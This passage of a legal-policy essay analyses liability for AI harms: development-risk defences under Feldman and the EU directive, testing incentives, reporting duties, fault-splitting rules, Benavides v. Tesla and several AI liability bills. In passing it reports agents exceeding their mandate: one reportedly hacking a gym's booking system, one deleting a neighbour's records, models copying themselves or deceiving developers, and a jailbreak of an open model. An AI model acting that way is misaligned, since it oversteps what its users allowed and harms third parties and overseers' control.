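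In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a woman sued the manufacturer of Declomycin, an antibiotic that had turned her teeth gray. Her father, a doctor, had given it to her between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child. The manufacturer said nobody knew of the side effect when it issued its early literature. This time the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is responsible only for dangers it knew of, or could have learned of from information reasonably obtainable when it distributed the product. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," the court wrote. It confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it, and three of the justices who had decided *Beshada* agreed.

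Under *Feldman*, manufacturers must still have an expert's knowledge, keep up with research, take complaints seriously and sometimes run their own tests. They also have to prove that the information was unobtainable. If they learn of a danger after the sale, they may have to warn people who already have the product. Lederle had won at trial, but the court ordered a new trial because the company had told the Food and Drug Administration about the discoloration in November 1962 and had not put a warning in Declomycin's literature until December 1963.

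Suppose a scheduling agent used by hospitals misranks patients whose records mix two languages, and a year after its release, researchers invent the first test that can detect this kind of fault. Under *Beshada*, the designer would be liable for injuries from the first day if a warning would have prevented them. Under *Feldman*, the designer could escape liability for the first year by proving that the methods of the time could not have found the fault. Once the test exists, the designer has to warn the hospitals.

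### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December). Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used purely for professional purposes, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law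 requires. In judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

Under the development-risk defence in Article 11, a company escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under the 1985 law, the court looked at the moment the product went into circulation. The new text adds the period in which the manufacturer still controls the product, which lasts as long as it can supply updates. A company that runs a model on its own servers may therefore keep control for the product's whole life. The designer of the scheduling agent could use the defence for the first year's injuries, but probably not for injuries after the new test appeared.

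The wording is open to dispute because it joins the two periods with "or". A defendant could argue that the defect only had to be undiscoverable at launch. That reading would make the added words pointless, so courts will probably reject it.

Under Article 11, a manufacturer is also normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product reached the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control.

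The directive does little about accidents during development, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents have intensified the debate about who should answer for harm during testing. A proposed AI Liability Directive might have filled some of the gaps, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are now divided over bringing such rules back.

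### What counts as knowledge

Courts explained the word "objective" in two older cases. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), the European Commission complained that a British statute had turned the defence into something like a negligence test by referring to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". In 1997 the Court of Justice ruled that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere at the time, regardless of the industry's habits or what the particular producer knew. The court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the statute any differently.

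The court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, illustrated accessibility with two researchers. One works at an American university and publishes in English in an international journal. The other works in Manchuria and publishes in Chinese in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. A European producer must know about the first researcher's discovery but not the second's.

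In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued after catching hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood services knew that some donations carried the virus, but for part of the period when these infections occurred they had no test to identify them. The judge, Michael Burton, rejected the defence. In his view, it covers only unknown dangers, so it didn't apply to a known danger that nobody could detect in a particular bag of blood.

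Designers of AI systems are in a similar position. They know that models sometimes invent facts or exceed their instructions, although they can't predict which answer or task will go wrong. On Burton's reasoning, the defence would cover only kinds of failure that nobody had yet recognised.

As in negligence, it matters how broadly a court describes the danger. Hepatitis from donated blood was a fairly specific danger, while the unpredictability of AI models is a much vaguer one. A court that treated knowledge of this unpredictability as knowledge of every defect would in effect abolish the defence. A sensible middle course is to ask whether accessible knowledge would have led an expert to test for the kind of fault in question. The English judgment doesn't bind EU courts, so they could choose a narrower reading than Burton's.

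### Presumptions in favor of the claimant

Article 10 helps claimants who can't see inside a product. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

| What has happened or been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this harm | The product was defective |
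| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The European presumption about obvious malfunctions resembles the doctrine Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law, but it is tougher on designers. It presumes a defect rather than carelessness, so designers cannot rebut it by showing that they worked carefully.

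The presumptions also make the development-risk defence harder to use. Suppose the scheduling agent puts a patient with an obvious heart emergency behind a routine operation, and nobody can explain why. The court presumes a defect, and the designer must prove that the best available knowledge could not have revealed it, which is difficult if the designer still doesn't know what the defect was.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

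The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished theirs (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had drafts. It reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany's parliament scheduled its final vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Sweden's government proposed its law a week later (Regeringskansliet 2026, *Stärkt skydd för den som drabbas av skador från bristfälliga produkter*). Austria had only finished consulting on a draft. Five days before the deadline, its government had still not sent parliament a bill (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue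 Produkthaftung*).

Delay matters to victims because an EU directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. If a country misses the deadline, an injured patient there would have to rely on existing national law, which the courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

Article 18 lets countries refuse the development-risk defence. A country that already excludes it may keep doing so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith, Finland excludes it entirely, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany allows it except for genetically engineered products. Luxembourg also excluded it under the 1985 law.

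A new exclusion must cover only specific categories of products, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. A government could try to deny the defence to designers of medical agents, for example, but not to all manufacturers. The country must also wait six months after notifying the Commission, unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that the remaining differences between countries may encourage claimants to look for a favourable court.

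### How each rule affects the search for risks

The court in *Beshada* predicted that denying the defence would encourage safety research. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) models a company that first decides whether to pay for information about a risk, then chooses its precautions based on what it has learned. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm its ignorance causes, so it buys information whenever the benefit to society exceeds the price. Negligence gives the same result if courts consider whether the company should have investigated. If they consider only whether it acted sensibly on what it knew, the company may do better by not investigating.

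Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has a hidden fault that would cause $20 million of harm this year. A study costing $1 million would reveal the fault, and a repair would cost $3 million. Repairing the agent without the study isn't worthwhile, because it would cost $3 million to prevent an expected $2 million of harm. Doing the study and repairing the agent only if it has the fault costs an expected $1.3 million, so the study saves society an expected $700,000.

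| Rule | Company's expected cost without the study | With the study | Does it investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only for what it actually knew | $0 | $1.3 million | No |
| Liable for what was discoverable, and existing methods would reveal the fault | $2 million | $1.3 million | Yes |
| Liable for what was discoverable, but the study needs a new method | $0 | $1.3 million | No |
| Liable even for undiscoverable faults | $2 million | $1.3 million | Yes |

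An objective standard, such as the one in *Feldman* or the European directive, therefore removes the reward for ignoring established tests but doesn't create one for inventing better tests. This is a serious limitation in AI, where methods for finding dangerous behavior are immature and AI companies develop many of them.

The figures also depend on victims being able to trace all the harm to the company. If they trace only a quarter of it, ignorance costs the company $500,000 even under the strictest rule, and it will skip the study. Victims would have to trace at least 65% of the harm for the study to pay for itself, and they could easily trace less because the agent's mistakes may look like ordinary human errors.

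Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and he thinks changing the liability rules cannot adequately solve this. He calls relying on liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate properly.

Shavell's analysis addresses part of that warning. Under an objective standard, a company can be liable for a danger it didn't know about if a known test would have revealed it. This gives companies a reason to test, and putting the burden of proof on them strengthens it. But the standard depends on accessible knowledge, and outsiders often can't examine an unreleased model or its training. Much of what anyone could know about the model therefore depends on what its designer chooses to investigate. If the designer doesn't look, a court may have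 little evidence that the danger was discoverable.

Disclosure is a harder problem, because the *Beshada* rule, which does most to encourage research, can also do most to discourage companies from disclosing what they find. Suppose the company discovers that its agent has been injuring patients for three years and that everyone had blamed the nurses. Under *Beshada*, publishing the discovery could expose the company to claims from all of those patients. If the fault really had been undiscoverable, the development-risk defence would protect the company from many of those claims, so it would have less to lose by disclosing.

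European courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. This makes it riskier to hide a bad test result. But a company has no results to disclose from a test it never ran, and the rule doesn't help victims who don't know they have a claim.

### Duties to test and monitor

The obvious response is to require the research directly. *AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023), a statement to the US Senate, proposed that developers have a duty to test for unexpected abilities, including the ability to act independently. They would also have to monitor their models after release, report harm, and repair or withdraw any model that remained dangerous. An agency would update these duties as testing methods improved.

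Arnold would have the law require more investigation before release when damage is hard to contain or repair, and emphasise quick detection when it is easy to contain. This is a sensible way to ration testing. Few hospitals would mind if a designer found a minor scheduling fault a week after release, but a model that copies itself onto other companies' servers may be impossible to recall.

The penalty for skipping a test must exceed what the company saves by skipping it. In the example where the study needs a new method, the company saves $1.3 million by not running the study. The maximum fine under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, would be too small even if the state caught every violation. If the state caught half of them, the fine would have to exceed $2.6 million. Letting the state stop the release until the company has run the test would be simpler and probably more effective.

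Europe already has duties of this kind. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and to report serious incidents. Authorities began enforcing the act's new rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Claimants may argue that a provider that skips these evaluations has broken a mandatory safety rule, and that the court should therefore presume the product is defective. But it is unclear whether a duty to test counts as a safety requirement for the product itself.

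A company can also comply on paper by giving the job to people with no money or authority. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, explains how the voluntary code accompanying the act addresses this. Providers that follow the code must decide who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the controls work, and must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

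Publicly funded research also helps under an objective standard, because one good test can raise the level of care expected of the whole industry without any change in the law. When a government institute publishes a new test, the test becomes accessible knowledge, and any designer who ignores it risks losing the development-risk defence.

### Reporting and protection for those who report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. California might therefore never receive a report about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

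Protecting people who report mistakes from punishment could bring in more information. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not if it involved a crime or an accident. In healthcare, a 2005 federal law keeps many safety reports that hospitals share with specialist organisations out of lawsuits, but patients can still obtain the original medical records.

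For AI, the law could similarly protect the report while leaving the logs, test results and other underlying facts available to claimants. If it protected everything a company sent to the regulator, companies would send in their worst evidence to keep it out of court. Even under the narrower protection, some victims will never learn that a report about their injury exists, so the regulator should be able to require the company to notify them. Employees need protection too, because a worker who knows about a danger may be the only check on a company that prefers not to report it.

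The federal government has so far demanded disclosure without offering protection. Eastland reports that the president's AI task force warned companies in October 2026 to disclose incidents "immediately" and remedy "any and all harm", and threatened unspecified consequences.

The demand may still speed up disclosure, because AI companies have many reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But the demand is much too vague to be a legal standard, since companies don't know which incidents count or what "immediately" means. Promising to pay for all harm also makes it more expensive to admit an incident that outsiders haven't noticed.

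A disclosure deadline also can't start before the company discovers the problem. In the Hugging Face incident, immediate disclosure would have saved at most the two days between OpenAI's first alert and its announcement, but better monitoring could have saved the eight days before the alert.

A legislature could combine these remedies by allowing the development-risk defence only if the designer had run the required tests, monitored the system and promptly reported what it found. The designer in the table would then face an expected cost of $2 million for skipping a required study, even one that needed a new method. If it did the work and still missed a fault, it would keep the defence and could disclose the fault later at less risk. The court in *Beshada* warned that juries would struggle to decide how much research was enough, so a regulator should set the requirements in advance.

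American states could adopt this rule by statute. EU countries have less freedom, because they can make the directive's rules stricter or more lenient only where the directive allows it. They could try to use Article 18 for a specific category, such as medical agents, but the EU itself would have to make the change for software in general.

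## Dividing responsibility between designers, deployers and users

Once a court decides that someone must pay for a patient's injury, the designer of the scheduling agent may blame the hospital that deployed it, and the hospital may blame the nurse who approved the delay. Both may be partly right. The law needs a way to choose among the three or divide the loss, and a rule for cases where one of them cannot pay.

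### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. As under strict liability, that party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Two years later, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test, placing the cost on whoever is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on that comparison. The refinement matters for AI because a hospital might be able to prevent an injury for a few dollars but have no way of knowing the danger exists.

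Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same agent, and it misreads records that mix two languages. The designer can retrain the model for $3 million. If each hospital instead paid someone $50,000 to check those records, the total would be $50 million, so the designer should bear the loss. Suppose instead that one hospital has given the agent an outdated list of its operating rooms. That hospital should bear the loss, because it can correct the list for $1,000, while the designer would have to inspect all 1,000 hospitals to find the error.

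| Stage | What might go wrong | Usual cheapest avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model misreads some records | Designer |
| Safeguards | The agent can postpone urgent surgery without asking | Designer, unless the hospital switched the check off |
| Configuration | The agent works from an outdated list of rooms | Hospital |
| Supervision | Nurses approve requests without reading them | Hospital, and sometimes the designer |
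| Instructions | A manager tells the agent to fill every room by Friday | The manager and the hospital, if they could see the danger |

A nurse who gets hundreds of requests a day can't study each one, even though one click would stop a bad decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they barely control. The hospital sets the nurse's workload and the designer decides how clearly the agent flags a dangerous delay, so either can fix the problem more easily than the nurse can.

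Responsibility also depends on what the user asked the agent to do. An Australian user's agent reportedly broke into a gym's booking software to get them a place in a full class. The user could easily have avoided the harm by accepting that the class was full. But someone who asks for a place in a class has little reason to expect a break-in, and the designer knows far more about what the agent might do. The user would bear more responsibility if they had told the agent to ignore the gym's rules.

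The principle works less well when two parties have to act together. The nurse review prevents injuries only if the designer makes the warnings clear and the hospital employs enough nurses. If the designer bears the whole loss, the hospital has no financial reason to hire those nurses. Dividing the loss gives both some financial reason to do their part.

### Splitting one loss

Suppose an injury costs $5 million, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the designer, 30% on the hospital and 10% on the patient, who ignored an instruction to report worsening chest pain. Most American states reduce a claimant's compensation by the claimant's share of the fault, which leaves $4.5 million. State rules differ mainly in what happens if the designer is bankrupt.

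| Rule | Patient receives if both can pay | Patient receives if the designer has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each defendant pays only its own share | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Joint and several liability: the patient can collect everything from either defendant | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |
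| Reallocation: the others absorb the missing share in proportion to their fault | $4.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Contributory negligence: a claimant with any fault gets nothing | $0 | $0 |

Under joint and several liability, the hospital can seek contribution from the designer, meaning repayment of the $3 million it paid on the designer's behalf. That right is worth nothing if the designer is bankrupt. The choice between these rules therefore mostly determines who bears the risk that a defendant can't pay.

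The cheapest-avoider principle favors making the hospital bear the risk that the designer can't pay, because the hospital chose the designer and could have checked its finances and insurance, while the patient could do neither. The usual objection is that a defendant with 1% of the fault might have to pay all the damages. Reallocation partly answers this objection by making a careless claimant share the shortfall, but a patient who did nothing wrong would still collect the full $5 million from the hospital.

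Cut-offs also apply to claimants. Maryland and a few other places still follow contributory negligence. Many states instead bar a claimant whose fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. Under a 50% bar, a patient with 49% of the fault in this example would be owed $2.55 million, while one with 50% would get nothing. One percentage point can therefore decide whether a patient recovers anything, although nobody can measure fault that precisely.

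A jury can't assign fault to an AI agent, because the agent isn't a legal person. If courts treated the agent like an employee, any fault a jury would have assigned to it would go to the company that deployed it. As an example of how this works for employees, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

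### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

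McGee settled with the claimants, and Tesla went to trial in federal court. Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what the system could do. On 1 August 2025 the jury found that the car was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

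The jury valued the claimants' losses at $129 million. Florida largely abolished joint and several liability in 2006, so Tesla owed only its own share, about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Tesla alone had to pay these, which brought its total to about $243 million.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, which Tesla had said it would appeal. Most of the money at stake is the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla argued that the cap should be based only on its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it is $387 million, and the punitive award would not be reduced. How fault is divided can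 therefore affect punitive damages as well as compensation.

McGee could have avoided the crash with almost no effort by watching the road. Tesla could have restricted where Autopilot worked with one software change for every car. Tesla's precaution is more dependable because some drivers will always look away. By splitting responsibility between McGee and Tesla, the jury recognised that neither precaution was taken.

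Splitting the loss this way can still leave the maker with too little reason to act. Suppose a $60 million redesign would prevent one crash like this one, and so $129 million of harm. The redesign is worth making, but it saves Tesla only $42.6 million in compensatory damages, so a company that expected no punitive award would skip it. In theory the problem would disappear if every driver were careful, because the maker of a defective car would then bear the whole loss, but inattentive drivers are a large part of the danger with a system like Autopilot. Joint and several liability would solve the problem whenever the driver can't pay, because the maker would then have to cover the driver's share.

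### Colorado's relative-fault rule

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, and it contained no formula for dividing a victim's loss between the developer and the deployer.

The replacement, passed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when someone sues under Colorado's antidiscrimination law over an important decision that an automated system materially influenced. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers and deployers then share liability in proportion to their fault. If a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects an applicant, and a court assigns 70% of a $200,000 loss to the developer and 30% to the landlord, the developer would owe $140,000 and the landlord $60,000.

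The rule prevents either company from escaping liability by blaming the other. It fits the cheapest-avoider principle fairly well, since a court can assign more fault to whichever company ignored the cheaper precaution. But dividing fault doesn't determine who covers the share of a company that has gone out of business. The law is also limited to discrimination, so it wouldn't help a patient whom the scheduling agent injured in some other way.

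### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It puts the loss on the developer first and brings in the deployer only in certain cases, according to a summary of the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*:

- A deployer that substantially modifies a system, or intentionally misuses it contrary to its intended use, is liable as if it were the developer.
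- If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the deployer stands in for it and can seek repayment from it.
- If the developer is in court and solvent, and the deployer neither modified nor misused the system, the court must dismiss the deployer.
- If both contributed to the harm, the court may hold them jointly and severally liable.

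The stand-in rule protects victims well and gives deployers a reason to buy from companies that can pay. The dismissal rule is weaker. Suppose a hospital carelessly gives the agent an outdated room list, or employs too few nurses to check its decisions. Neither mistake looks like a substantial modification, and neither is intentional misuse, so the hospital would be dismissed from the case even though it was the cheapest avoider. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, so the patient could probably still sue the hospital for negligence in a state court, but that would require a second lawsuit. Adding careless configuration and supervision to the grounds for deployer liability would avoid the second lawsuit.

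The bill also makes contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system. This applies to contracts between developers and deployers as well as those with consumers. The word "unreasonably" leaves room for two large companies to agree on a sensible division of liability.

### The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill

The Future of Life Institute, which drafted the model bill on catastrophic harm, also drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. This second model bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If a defective model causes harm, the developer, the deployer and any distributor whose conduct was a proximate cause would be jointly and severally liable. They could then recover from one another. The court would consider how much each contributed to the harm and to the defect,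 what each knew about the model's risks, and how close each one's actions were to the injury.

Like the institute's other bill, this one voids contracts that make another company cover the developer's liability. Its findings state that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to businesses that have limited ability to test the underlying model. A small hospital would struggle to refuse such a term, and if it signs, the developer has less reason to fix faults that only the developer can find.

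Nguyen and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of these contracts. They think developers and deployers, as corporations, are well placed to negotiate how to share the risk. This view has some merit. If a hospital insists on running the agent without nurse review, a contract that makes the hospital pay for the resulting injuries puts the loss on the party that caused it. Under the bill, the designer couldn't rely on that contract, though it could still ask a court to make the hospital contribute. A better rule would void agreements that cover defects in the model and allow those that cover the deployer's own choices. In either case, the patient should be able to collect from both the designer and the hospital, since the patient never agreed to the contract.

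Two other parts of the bill need redrafting. The bill makes each party jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A hospital with 30% of the fault could argue that this wording limits its liability to 30% of the loss, which would turn the rule into several liability. The bill also defines a deployer as anyone who uses a frontier model, even for personal purposes. A student who carelessly used a defective chatbot could therefore owe someone else's entire loss. The institute's bill on catastrophic harm exempts people who only use a model, and this one should at least exempt individuals acting outside a business.

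### The Hawley and Murphy bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act, Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents, would amend the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Graham wrote on 1 October 2026 that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, that they had announced plans to introduce it.

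Two news reports differ on the test a US Senate bill on AI agents would apply to developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says the bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), says operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

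On that account, the developer's test is closer to negligence than to recklessness. Almost every developer of a leading model knows the model can hack, so the case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That is a sensible standard for compensation but too low for the bill's criminal penalties, which Murphy has said could send executives to jail.

The difference between the two tests fits the cheapest-avoider principle. A small business that runs an agent usually can't tell whether the agent will break into another company's network, so the business should be liable only if it knew of the danger. The developer can test for that danger. But the operator's test may be too lenient for a large company that customises an agent and gives it powerful credentials. Such a company can foresee much of what the agent might do with them, and requiring actual knowledge would reward the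 company for not investigating the risks.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, would treat developers and deployers more alike. He told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, LaCasse reports, that victims should be able to sue both when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and that both should be strictly liable if the attack leads to death or serious physical injury. This would make it much easier for victims to find a defendant, but Congress would still have to decide how developers and deployers share the loss.

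### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so after releasing one, the developer can't monitor how people use it, fix faults in their copies or recall the model. Users can also remove its safeguards. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud provider's computers, and the agent harms another company.

Anat Lior argues in Axios that leading laboratories are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. This is right in most cases where the developer runs the model on its own servers. With an open model, the party that can most easily prevent harm changes over time. Only the developer can decide how to train the model and whether to publish it. Later, the company that retrains the model or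 removes its safeguards knows most about the new version, and the cloud provider may be the only one able to shut it down.

The Future of Life Institute's bill leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer. A developer is no longer treated as the manufacturer only if it proves that someone else altered the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Changes it should have known the release would enable don't qualify. Because people are widely known to remove safeguards from open models, the developer of an open model could rarely use this exception, even if a criminal removed the safeguards.

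The case for such a strict rule is that publication can't be undone, so the developer should consider the consequences first. 葉 reports that the security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The case against it is that the developer of an open model collects little of the benefit the model creates. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models are more likely to do the opposite. If the companies are right, making developers pay for every foreseeable alteration would discourage useful releases.

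The institute also seems to put the burden of proof on the wrong party. The original developer may never have seen the altered version, while the company that altered it has the files and logs. That company should have to keep them, and if it doesn't, the court should presume that the alteration caused the harm.

Developers abroad are harder to reach. The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, but a developer with no American business could ignore this, and people could still download its model. The bill's stand-in rule would then matter a good deal. Suppose a hospital can choose between two scheduling agents:

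| | Free agent, unreachable developer | Licensed agent, solvent developer |
|---|---|---|
| License fee | $0 | $1.5 million a year, including the developer's expected damages |
| Harm from defects | $2 million a year | $1 million a year |
| Hospital's cost without the stand-in rule | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Hospital's cost with the stand-in rule | $2 million | $1.5 million |

The licensed agent costs society $1.5 million a year and the free one $2 million, but without the rule the hospital chooses the free one and leaves patients with $2 million of harm. The rule leads it to buy the licensed one instead. The hospital would still choose an open model that really was safer, because it would have less harm to pay for. The rule therefore discourages dangerous open models without discouraging safe ones, as long as deployers can tell them apart. Small businesses often can't, and might have to rely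 on insurance or a cloud provider's guarantee instead.

### How mock jurors divide the fault

In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues tested how ordinary people divide the blame when a generative AI system is involved. They recruited 199 adults in the United States through an online platform, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each judged two of four invented cases in which the victim lost $100,000:

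- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice and posted the recordings online. A scammer used one to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI system's advice to see a doctor, followed a friend's suggestion to fast and ended up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers.
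- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website. It deleted a neighbor's business records from a server they shared, and the neighbor had ignored advice to make backups.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that developed and deployed the system, and the system itself. About 36% blamed the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

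Participants had given the AI system some of the fault in 97 judgments. In 71 of these (73%), at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some of this shift is arithmetic, because the remaining parties' shares all rise when one party drops out and the others keep the same proportions. After the researchers allowed for this, the victim or the user still gained share in 27% of the judgments.

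Three participants gave identical first answers in the manuscript case: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. Their second answers would lead to very different results if the user had no money.

| Second answer (victim / company / user) | Victim collects under several liability | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
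| 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The 73% figure counts as leakage only if the company should be held responsible for everything the AI system does, which the researchers use as a benchmark but don't fully endorse. The 27% figure is better evidence of a real shift, but it may include people who would have changed their answers anyway, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI system still on the list.

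In the last stage, participants learned how their percentages would turn into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed. Some saw rules without cut-offs, while others saw a rule with one, such as a bar on claims by victims who were at least 50% at fault. Those who saw a cut-off could restore a victim's compensation by shifting a little fault across it, but they did so in only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the group that saw no cut-off. One participant lowered the victim's fault in the data-loss case from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the claim, and gave the same reasons as before. None of the participants who crossed the cut-off and explained why mentioned the money.

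Together, the cut-off rules raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the cut-off by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6. The estimates for single rules are less certain. The effect was 0.6 points for joint and several liability but could be as high as 7.5, and it could be as high as 14.9 for the version with a 51% threshold. Real verdicts suggest a stronger response. In a 2012 study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, Eli Best and John Donohue found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim than juries in states without one. Unlike the participants, real jurors also deliberate together and hear from lawyers.

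The researchers recommend joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. The experiment gives some reassurance that jurors wouldn't find a rich company at fault just to make it pay. Joint and several liability wouldn't help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments. It could also make the restaurant owner pay for the neighbor's entire remaining loss.

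A judge could deal with the problem more directly by instructing jurors to count the AI system's actions as the conduct of the company responsible for it, as the Pennsylvania court did with the employee. In the experiment, one company had both designed and deployed the system. When the designer and deployer are different companies, the instruction would have to name one of them for each failure. It would name the designer if the behavior came from training, and the deployer if it came from how the deployer set the system up.

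## Paying for harms larger than a company can cover

Joint and several liability protects victims only if the defendants have enough money between them. An AI disaster could cost more than any developer owns, and a developer that can't pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one.

### The judgment-proof problem

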